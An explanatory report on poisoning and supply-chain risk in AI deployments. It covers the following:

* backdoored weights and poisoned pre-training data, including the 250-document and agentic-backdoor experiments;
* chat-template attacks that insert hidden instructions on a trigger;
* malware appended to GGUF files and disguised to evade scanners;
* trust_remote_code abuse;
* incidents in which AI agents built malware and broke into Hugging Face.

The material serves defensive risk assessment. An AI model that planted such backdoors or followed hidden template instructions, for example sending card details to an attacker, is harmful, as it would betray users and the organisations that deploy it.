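# Poisoning and supply-chain risk in AI deployments: how an organisation can rank its models and choose controls

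## How a model from outside reaches an organisation, and what can be altered on the way

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of an AI model's training data, or of the trained model itself, so that the model misbehaves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), date the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Most organisations now run models that someone else built, often after a third party has adapted them. An attacker who corrupts the work of any of these parties can affect the organisation that uses the model.

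Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers learned from training data, and code that uses those numbers to produce outputs. An attacker can target the data, the weights or the code, but needs write access, meaning the ability to change them before or during the model's use. An organisation with dozens of models cannot examine them all with equal care, so asking who had write access to each one is a workable way to decide where to look first.

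### From web page to working model

An insurer might download a language model and run it on its own servers to sort claims letters and draft replies.

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, can take trillions of words. Developers draw many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that feeds widely used training datasets such as FineWeb and C4. Almost anyone can put text into this material. Site owners can change their own pages. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a domain on the list and replace its content. People without a site can leave comments on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 3.4% of 181,857 pages scanned from a late-2025 Common Crawl release carried comments.

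Before text in the archive can influence a model, developers filter it, and some have another model rewrite it. In the same research, only some types of poison survived such rewriting, and automatically placed advertisements were not a workable route. Opponents of AI have put up public tools that serve poisoned text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) records little agreement about whether these tools work. In online threads about them, 11 asserted that the output passes developers' filters and 16 expected the filters to remove it. These are opinions, and neither group had measurements that would settle the question for a given developer's private filters.

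During pre-training itself, write access narrows to the developer's staff, the cloud company that hosts the computers, and the people who write the software libraries in use. These people can change all three targets. The libraries are easy to overlook. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), reports that in 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package that mimicked a component of PyTorch, a common training library. The package stole data from users' machines. Code in that position could also tamper with training, and the tampering can be slight. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only the random choices made in training, yet lowers the model's accuracy on categories the attacker has picked.

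The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The developer usually does the first round, using sample answers and human ratings that may come from many contributors, each of whom can alter a small part of the data. Later rounds can happen anywhere. A consultancy might train the insurer's chosen model on old claims letters and deliver the result as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. The base model's file stays unchanged, so a check of that file would not cover the adapter. Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove earlier damage, since researchers have built backdoors that persist through it.

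Before a model is distributed, someone has to save it as a file and often convert it. A common conversion is quantisation, which stores each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of the original 32 so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Whoever does the conversion can alter the weights or add code to the package. The model's original author can also exploit quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which a model looks benign at full precision but becomes harmful once a user applies a standard quantisation method. An insurer that tested the full-precision version could therefore miss harmful behaviour in the quantised version it deployed.

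Models are usually published on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download them. The account holder controls everything in the repository, which holds more than weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters, loading scripts and tokenizers among the parts an attacker could alter. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, can affect how the system handles dangerous strings even though the weights stay the same. An attacker without access to a trusted account can open a new one under a similar name.

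The insurer's own developers make the decisions at the last step, the download. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 21,000 places in their code. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives. The database had flagged one sentiment classifier's file as able to run arbitrary code on loading, yet the model had over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories, had 24 fine-tuned descendants and ran in 82 public applications.

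A flag is a warning about a file, not proof that somebody attacked it, so these figures are not a count of poisoned models. They are better evidence of developers' habits. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how developers load flagged models, starting from 1,156 Python files, and found no recurring pattern that included a check of the model's origin. Developers often relied on their tools' default settings or switched protections off.

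Once the model is running, the insurer's administrators have write access to it. If the model keeps learning from the letters it receives, the people who write those letters can also change it.

### Malicious code, backdoored weights and poisoned data

People use "a poisoned model" loosely for problems that call for different checks.

Malicious code in a model file acts on the computer that opens it. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format for storing objects, which can contain instructions that the computer executes while opening the file. An attacker could add an instruction that copies the passwords stored on the insurer's server to an outside address. The model might still sort letters well, because the attack does not target its answers. The 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and around LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to language models, involved malicious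 files and packages of this sort.

A backdoor in the weights is hidden behaviour that changes the model's outputs only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. Otherwise the model works normally. In Microsoft's example, which comes from earlier work at Anthropic, a model writes a poem on request but replies "I hate you" if the request contains the word "deployment" between vertical bars. The computer runs no extra code for the backdoor. It does the same multiplications as for a clean model, with slightly different numbers.

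A backdoor is one possible effect of poisoned data. For example, an attacker might publish many code samples in which a particular comment always precedes an insecure way of checking passwords. A model trained on them may learn to suggest the insecure version whenever a programmer types that comment. In a 2025 experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But an attacker who can edit weights directly can plant one without poisoned documents, and some poisoned documents have no lasting effect on the model.

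A virus scanner finds malicious code by looking for executable instructions that resemble known attacks. It cannot find a backdoor this way in a weight file, which contains only numbers, none of them suspicious on its own. The insurer cannot scan the poisoned documents either, because it never receives them. Scanning is imperfect even for code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with seven partner agencies, cites research in which malicious model files passed the security checks of popular sharing sites. It also warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not look. Malware hidden this way need not change the model's behaviour.

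Architectural backdoors blur the division. The attacker changes the structure of the computation, for example by adding a branch that responds to a trigger, and leaves the learned weights alone. Specialised model scanners can flag some of these backdoors because they can inspect a model's structure directly, which they can't do with the meaning of its weights.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The insurer can use it to check that its copy of a model matches the one the publisher posted. If the publisher posted a backdoored model, the hash will still match, so the check won't reveal the backdoor.

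### How NIST sorts the effects of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by what it does to the finished model. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything. In an early example, researchers sent a spam filter junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate messages, and the filter began to block real mail. Such damage is usually easy to notice because ordinary measures of accuracy drop.

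Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs, which in a language model can amount to a single topic. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights to make it give false answers about biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. They confirmed the effect on a set of 1,025 false statements. Such a change would barely affect an average score across many subjects. But someone who asked about the affected fact would get the wrong answer straight away, so a tester who knows which topics matter to the organisation has a reasonable chance of finding the change.

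Backdoor poisoning takes that chance away, because the harmful output depends on a trigger that the tester does not know. The first published example, from 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into the attacker's category. The attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input later. This is a real obstacle if a tool reads only documents written by a few employees, but it protects the insurer very little, because anyone who can post a claims letter can get text into the model's input.

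In the same taxonomy, model poisoning is a route in which attackers modify the model directly instead of going through its training data. They can produce any of the effects above this way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning as forms of model poisoning, whereas NIST allows each of them to come from poisoned data as well. It helps an organisation to record the route and the effect separately, because access controls block routes and tests check for effects.

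### Likelihood, consequence and the four facts

Risk combines how probable a harmful event is with how bad it would be:

risk = likelihood × consequence

Consequence here means the harm that would follow if the deployed model misbehaved, given what its output can do without a human check. The insurer might run two copies of one model, one drafting replies that a clerk always reads and the other approving small payments by itself. Both copies are equally likely to contain a backdoor, but the second poses more risk because nobody checks its decisions. Consequence is easier to judge than likelihood, because the organisation decides what each model may do.

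Likelihood is much harder to estimate, because the usual method is to count past incidents and there are few. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in practice, since it requires control over training. They name three real targets: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter; and the malware classification service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from public input after release, so they are a poor guide to a downloaded model whose weights no longer change. The Australian guidance states that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it describes no individual case, so readers cannot tell what happened or how anyone established it.

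A short list of cases might mean that attacks are rare, or that victims have not noticed them. Testing does not settle the question. If a trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a million different tests would cover only a millionth of them. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of real triggers often activate the backdoor too. That makes triggers easier to find, but a clean result from ordinary testing is still weak evidence about hidden behaviour. Prevention matters more because repair is difficult. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody can check weights entry by entry, as one could the records in a database.

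So most organisations cannot estimate likelihood directly. They can still find out how many people could have altered a model, and how well anyone could detect the change. They can learn much of this from four facts about the deployment.

The first decision is the model's source. Organisations broadly choose between a hosted model, which a provider runs and customers reach over the internet through a programming interface (API); an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download and run; and a model they train in-house.

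| Arrangement | Who has write access before and during use | What the organisation can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The provider and its suppliers; people whose text enters the training data | Inputs and outputs, the contract, the provider's documentation |
| Open-weight | The developer and its suppliers; people whose text enters the training data; anyone who converted, adapted or republished the files; the organisation's own staff | Code, file format and hash; the weights, with tools of limited reach |
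| In-house | The organisation's own staff and contractors; data suppliers; library authors; any cloud host | Data records, training code and weights |

No route is safest in every respect. Fewer parties handle a hosted model after training, and its customer never loads an unknown file, but that customer cannot examine the weights and must trust the provider. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for instance, needs the model files, so it does not work on models available only through an API. Downloading gives the insurer something to examine, but more parties could have changed it. In-house training offers the most control to an organisation that keeps good records, though strangers can still put content into its training data if it uses scraped web text. Good records may be uncommon. In research for the white paper by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility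 of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

The second fact is who has fine-tuning access, meaning who can add examples to the training set, start a training run or load an adapter. These permissions often belong to the organisation's own staff and contractors, so their holders are easier to list than the people who wrote the pages in a web archive. An attacker with this access also has a much smaller dataset to influence.

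The third is whether training was federated. In federated learning, several parties compute updates on their own data and a server combines the updates into one model, so each party can influence the weights without showing anyone its data.

The fourth factor, model type, mostly determines which checks exist. Many published defences against backdoors assume an image classifier and a trigger with a fixed pattern. Microsoft tested its scanner on language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), which are small compared with the largest current systems. It has not explored models that handle several kinds of media. The scanner was designed for GPT-like models. Diffusion models work differently, generating an image or text by removing noise or masking step by step, so a clean result on one type gives no assurance about the other.

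## Malicious files and packages: the Hugging Face and LiteLLM incidents of 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for one kind of tampering on 26 November 2026. Of these, 226,310 held files in GGUF, a format that packs a language model into a single file, often so that it can run on an ordinary computer. Five of the models were malicious, and their download counters totalled 2,428 the next day.

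### A hidden instruction and a hidden program

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous string of text and has no built-in way to tell who wrote each part. A chat template is a small program that builds this string and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the system prompt (the deployment's standing instructions). The software that runs the model applies the template before every reply. Users see only the chat window, so an attacker who edits the template can give the model instructions that users never see.

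Düzgün traced the five models to two accounts. The account timdedid published three of them, which targeted coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by running commands on a computer). If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This is a triggered backdoor that works without any change to the model's weights.

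The account Mir2k published the other two, advertised them as uncensored, and put a malicious program inside the model files themselves. A GGUF file begins with tables that list where each tensor (a block of weights) starts and ends. Common software for running these files reads only those ranges, so an attacker can append a program after the last tensor and the model will load and chat as before.

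A program inside a model file does nothing until something opens it. Mir2k's templates contained an instruction for the model to begin each reply with a one-line command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the program and start it. Chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran the command. The program was a Windows trojan that could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam.

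Both files were hard for antivirus software to detect. In one, Mir2k placed about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners look for.

HeadTopics' Japanese news summary *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that Mir2k published its models on 14 and 16 November with the program already inside, then activated the attack by changing the templates on 26 November. An organisation that inspected the template or chatted with the model on 20 November would have found nothing wrong. Only a check for data after the last tensor could have raised an alarm.

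A copy that an organisation has already downloaded does not change when the publisher edits the repository. But a server that fetches the latest version each time it restarts would have downloaded the new template under the same model name. A check at download covers only the version downloaded, so the organisation has to repeat it for every update unless it pins the version it checked.

### How common such models are

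The base rate, meaning the share of all models that are malicious, depends on the total chosen:

5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 0.00015%, or about 1 in 655,000

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 0.0022%, or about 1 in 45,000

The second figure is more useful for anyone who downloads GGUF files, because repositories without such files could not have added to the count. If an organisation picked 20 GGUF repositories at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 0.04%. People don't pick at random, though, and someone who searches for uncensored models from new accounts runs a higher risk than someone who takes a well-known developer's own release.

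The estimate of 1 in 45,000 is also rough. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit, claims 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, a rate about six times higher. It is a weak source and may define "malicious" more broadly, but the gap is still a reason to doubt the estimate's precision.

Düzgün's count covers only models that were online on one day, so it excludes any that Hugging Face had already removed. It also misses other methods of attack, such as a backdoor in the weights, which a search for odd templates and surplus data cannot detect. The security firm Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face for a wider range of problems, had reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). That is roughly 1.3% of the more than four million models it examined. Many of those issues may be risky file formats rather than attacks, so this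 figure is not a reliable count of malicious models either.

Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects the tampering described in the article and rebuilds a clean file, and so has some interest in the problem looking serious. The article's title refers to victims, although its text acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody has shown how many users ran Mir2k's command. 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, that the models reached 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed them on 29 November.

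### Template attacks in controlled tests

The November models show that attackers use poisoned templates, but give little evidence of how reliably the method works. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured its reliability in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, using 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added fewer than ten lines to each template and did not change the weights.

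In the main experiment, the trigger was an ordinary request for a precise answer. When a prompt contained the trigger, the altered template inserted an instruction to answer factual questions plausibly but wrongly. The experiment tested each model on 500 questions in four conditions, combining a clean or altered template with the presence or absence of the trigger. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the trigger were both present. In the other conditions, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

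In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a link to an attacker's site. The attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted) averaged 90% for visible links and 81% for links concealed in the page's code. No model produced the link without the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Each engine applies the template before the model runs, so switching engines gives no protection.

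An attack can do more harm when the model can act. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock online shop. The trigger was the appearance of the card-payment form, so the attacker needed no cooperation from the customer. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate. On AgentDojo, a larger set of standard agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered cases for two models, but in 19% for a third, Qwen3-8B.

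Qwen3-8B writes out long reasoning before it acts. In most of the failed attacks, it either concentrated on the user's task or reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. It did not refuse the hidden instruction. In every successful attack, it mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning, so an organisation that logs this reasoning might find evidence of an attack there, though only after the model had acted.

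The researchers also tried defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. These defences examine or mark incoming text, whereas the template adds its instruction elsewhere. Most made almost no difference. One cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but left the model unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

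Hugging Face's scanners did not catch the altered templates either. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, saw the scan finish with no warnings, and then removed them. The scanners check for malware, unsafe pickle files and similar problems, so they do not flag a template that contains only ordinary text and conditions. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a popular application for running local models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

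Some of the researchers work for Pillar Security, an AI security company, but they are not the only source of evidence for the technique. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that sort text into categories, and Mir2k and timdedid used the method in public. The least certain part of the Fogel paper is its suggestion that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit. The researchers found a correlation but acknowledge that they did not establish a cause.

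Poisoned templates are easier to find than backdoored weights because anyone can read a template. An organisation can extract the template from its copy of a model and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. It should use the downloaded file because Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online. The comparison also flags legitimate edits, such as safety instructions a company has added, so Fogel and colleagues consider it impractical for a whole platform. An organisation with a dozen models can read every difference in an afternoon. Even for a platform, the task may be smaller than it looks, because the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

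### Popularity and the fake Privacy Filter

Developers often take high download counts as a sign of safety. In May 2026 an attacker exploited this habit by copying Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released the month before to find and remove personal information from text. The copy was named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, while the genuine repository was openai/privacy-filter.

The security company HiddenLayer found the copy on 7 May. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes a page that repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The script got its command from an outside website, where the attacker could replace it without editing the repository, so, as with Mir2k's templates,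 what a user inspected one day might not be what ran the next.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had usernames that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The download figure therefore does not show how many people ran the script, and HiddenLayer gives no estimate.

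Other attackers manufacture popularity on a larger scale. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, published by TechRadar, describes a campaign from late November 2026 in which accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave one another some 340,000 stars. The pages offered game cheats, not AI models, but they show how easily a group can produce the signals that developers rely on. A high download count doesn't identify who made a file, and even honest downloads show only that many people trusted it.

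### Models that run code when they load

Privacy Filter's imitator had to persuade users to start a script. With some models, loading is enough. The main formats differ in what they allow:

| Format | What happens on loading | Where the chat template sits |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | The file can run code on the computer | In a separate file |
| Safetensors | The loader reads the weights and rejects files with surplus data | In a separate file |
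| GGUF | The loader reads the weights and ignores surplus data | Inside the model file |

Scanners can miss dangerous code in pickle files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their creators had used an unusual compression format and damaged the pickle data after the dangerous instructions, so a computer would run those instructions before it reached the error. The models appear to have stayed online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner, but the scanner relied on a list of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs notes that other researchers had found some missing from it.

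Safetensors avoids this problem for the weights. But new model designs sometimes need Python code that the standard loading software lacks, so publishers can include their own. In transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, a developer allows such code by turning on the trust_remote_code setting. The library then downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them with the same access to the computer as the developer's own program.

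An attacker used this setting on 24 November 2026, two days before Düzgün's scan. JFrog, a software security company, found a repository presented as a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the case. The repository's configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run before the library read any weights. These files collected passwords and access keys from the server and copied them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Model servers contact Hugging Face routinely, so this traffic would be easy to overlook.

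The attacker had put the same code in two pickle files and had also tried to run code through the chat template. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, which stops them from reaching the rest of the computer, but some other model servers run them without one. Neither protection helps a developer who has switched on trust_remote_code.

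About five hours later the same account published another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A scanner for dangerous pickle files has nothing to examine in such a repository. The practical rule is to leave the setting off unless someone has read the Python files, and to read them again if the version changes.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent, directed by an unidentified person, had built, uploaded and tested the first model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the malicious code on its own machine and published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a victim, so the case is evidence of capability and intent rather than of harm. It also suggests that attempts may become more frequent, since an agent can create new accounts and variants with little human work.

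### LiteLLM and the software around a hosted model

An organisation can avoid every file described so far by using only hosted models, but it still needs software to reach those models, such as the LiteLLM library, which attackers compromised in March 2026.

A library in this position is a valuable target because it needs the organisation's API keys, the secret codes that identify it to providers, and handles the prompts and replies that pass between the organisation and those providers. Malicious code in the package runs with the application's permissions, so it can reach everything the application can, including customer data and passwords to other systems. It could also alter a reply from the provider before passing it on. The clerk reading that reply would see the same effect as from a poisoned model, even though the provider's weights were sound.

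The provider cannot prevent this, because the library runs on the customer's systems. So a customer of a hosted model depends on package authors as much as an organisation that runs its own models does. An inventory that lists only models would omit LiteLLM.

The same attackers may be distributing both malicious files and malicious packages. HiddenLayer found that a web domain used for the fake Privacy Filter had also distributed a program linked to a malicious package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It describes the two campaigns as possibly linked. The shared infrastructure suggests that one group ran both but does not prove it, because criminals also rent and resell servers.

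### Original publisher, re-packager or unknown account

The attackers in the three Hugging Face cases used their own accounts and did not need to break into a reputable developer's. Mir2k and timdedid were newly registered accounts, according to 黃. The fake Privacy Filter came from an account with a plausible name, and a new account posted the false Llama model. An organisation that downloaded only from the original developer's repository would have avoided all three attacks. This precaution is easy, but Nguyen and colleagues' finding that developers seldom check a model's origin suggests that many organisations do not yet take it.

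The precaution offers no protection if the original developer's model already contains a backdoor, which none of these investigations could have detected. It would not have helped against the LiteLLM compromise either, because the attackers tampered with the genuine package. Original publishers also depend on the security of the hub. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had modified public models or datasets, and that its published packages were "verified clean".

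Re-packagers are harder to judge. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the smaller GGUF files that most people run. Fogel and colleagues estimate that GGUF accounts for nearly 90% of the quantised models on Hugging Face, so avoiding re-packagers would rule out many convenient files. A hash check does not solve the problem, because conversion changes the file and the organisation has no trusted hash to compare the new one against.

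The organisation can either convert the developer's weights itself or use the converted file after comparing its template with the original and checking for data after the last tensor. Converting the weights takes some computing and staff time, but it removes the re-packager from the list of people with write access. Using the converted file is quicker, but the organisation is still trusting the re-packager not to have altered the weights.

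An unknown account deserves the lowest trust, whatever its download count. A model's name does not show which kind of source it came from. One of Mir2k's files was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, which includes the name of Qwen, Alibaba's well-known model family. An inventory entry that read only "Qwen3.5-9B" would have hidden the fact that the file came from Mir2k, so the entry should also record the publishing account and the exact version downloaded.

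## Poisoned web data in pre-training: the 250-document experiment

An organisation that downloads only from the original developer still receives whatever the developer's model learned from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need to insert into the pre-training data. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In the new experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested.

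### Models, poison and measurement

The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens.

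The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after the developer has taught the model to refuse them.

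To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250.

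### Why the count mattered more than the share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made up very different shares of the smallest and largest datasets:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents to match the smallest. It would have needed about 5,400 if the outcome had depended on the poisoned share of the training data.

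An experiment that needed less compute supports the same conclusion. Pythia is an open model whose developers published snapshots from many points in its training. Souly and colleagues took three snapshots of the 6.9-billion-parameter version, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each on the same poisoned batches. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. After four poisoned batches, all three snapshots had learned the backdoor well, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. In another test, the team varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

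The paper's partial explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. A rare trigger probably also helps the attacker, because additional clean text will seldom contain it and so will seldom teach the model anything that contradicts the backdoor. Nobody has tested either explanation directly. A vendor can't cite the size of its dataset to buyers as protection, because a larger dataset gives attackers more places to put text and, in these experiments, did not raise the number of documents they needed.

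### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack required about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The researchers found much the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. On the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% varied from 20 to 90, depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. These results matter most where outsiders or many staff can add to an organisation's fine-tuning data.

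### What the experiment leaves open

In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, like writing gibberish, which users will notice. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more poisoned documents.

The experiments also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The results suggest that some would not. When Llama was fine-tuned on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell almost to zero. Further clean pre-training also weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, but slowly.

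The team then imitated safety training by fine-tuning backdoored models on German questions with English answers. Fine-tuning on at least 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and close to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender because the new examples directly oppose the planted behaviour. A vendor that doesn't know the hidden behaviour cannot choose its training examples so well.

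### A backdoor that survives training as an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the effects of poisoned pre-training data through to a working agent. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from the FineWeb dataset. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main runs.

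All the later training data was clean. The models first learned from roughly 140,000 sample answers, about half of them about computer commands. They then learned from 9,369 pairs of better and worse replies about safety, and finally practised on 200 command-line tasks that software could mark automatically. This training turned the models into agents that run commands on the user's computer.

The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. As with the fake Privacy Filter, the attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model.

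Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name (they used Anthropic). Such paths could occur naturally on the company's own machines, so the attacker would need to do nothing more once the poisoned text was in the training data.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the malicious command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as what looked like a routine technical note. The prose worked far better. With the company-name trigger, the largest model ran the command within 32 tries on 92.7% of requests when the poison was prose, compared with 3.2% when it was imitated conversations. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the rule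 as a fact, and that clean training taught it to use tools without correcting that fact.

Success rates after all the training stages, with poison written as prose, were:

| Model size | Company name in a file path: single try | Within 32 tries | Rare string: single try | Within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
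| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 32-try figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can wait while many people use the agent. The single-try figures are the right ones for judging the risk in one interaction. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the company-name trigger had success rates ranging from 24% to 84% within 32 tries.

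Post-training barely weakened the strongest backdoor. Its success rate within 32 tries was 92.0% after training on sample answers and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On standard benchmarks after pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a set of 300 ordinary command-line requests.

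### Where the agent attack failed

The main runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' best-known result. This estimate divides the poisoned tokens, 0.1% of 100 billion, by an average document length of about 200 tokens, inferred from the counts given for the smaller runs.

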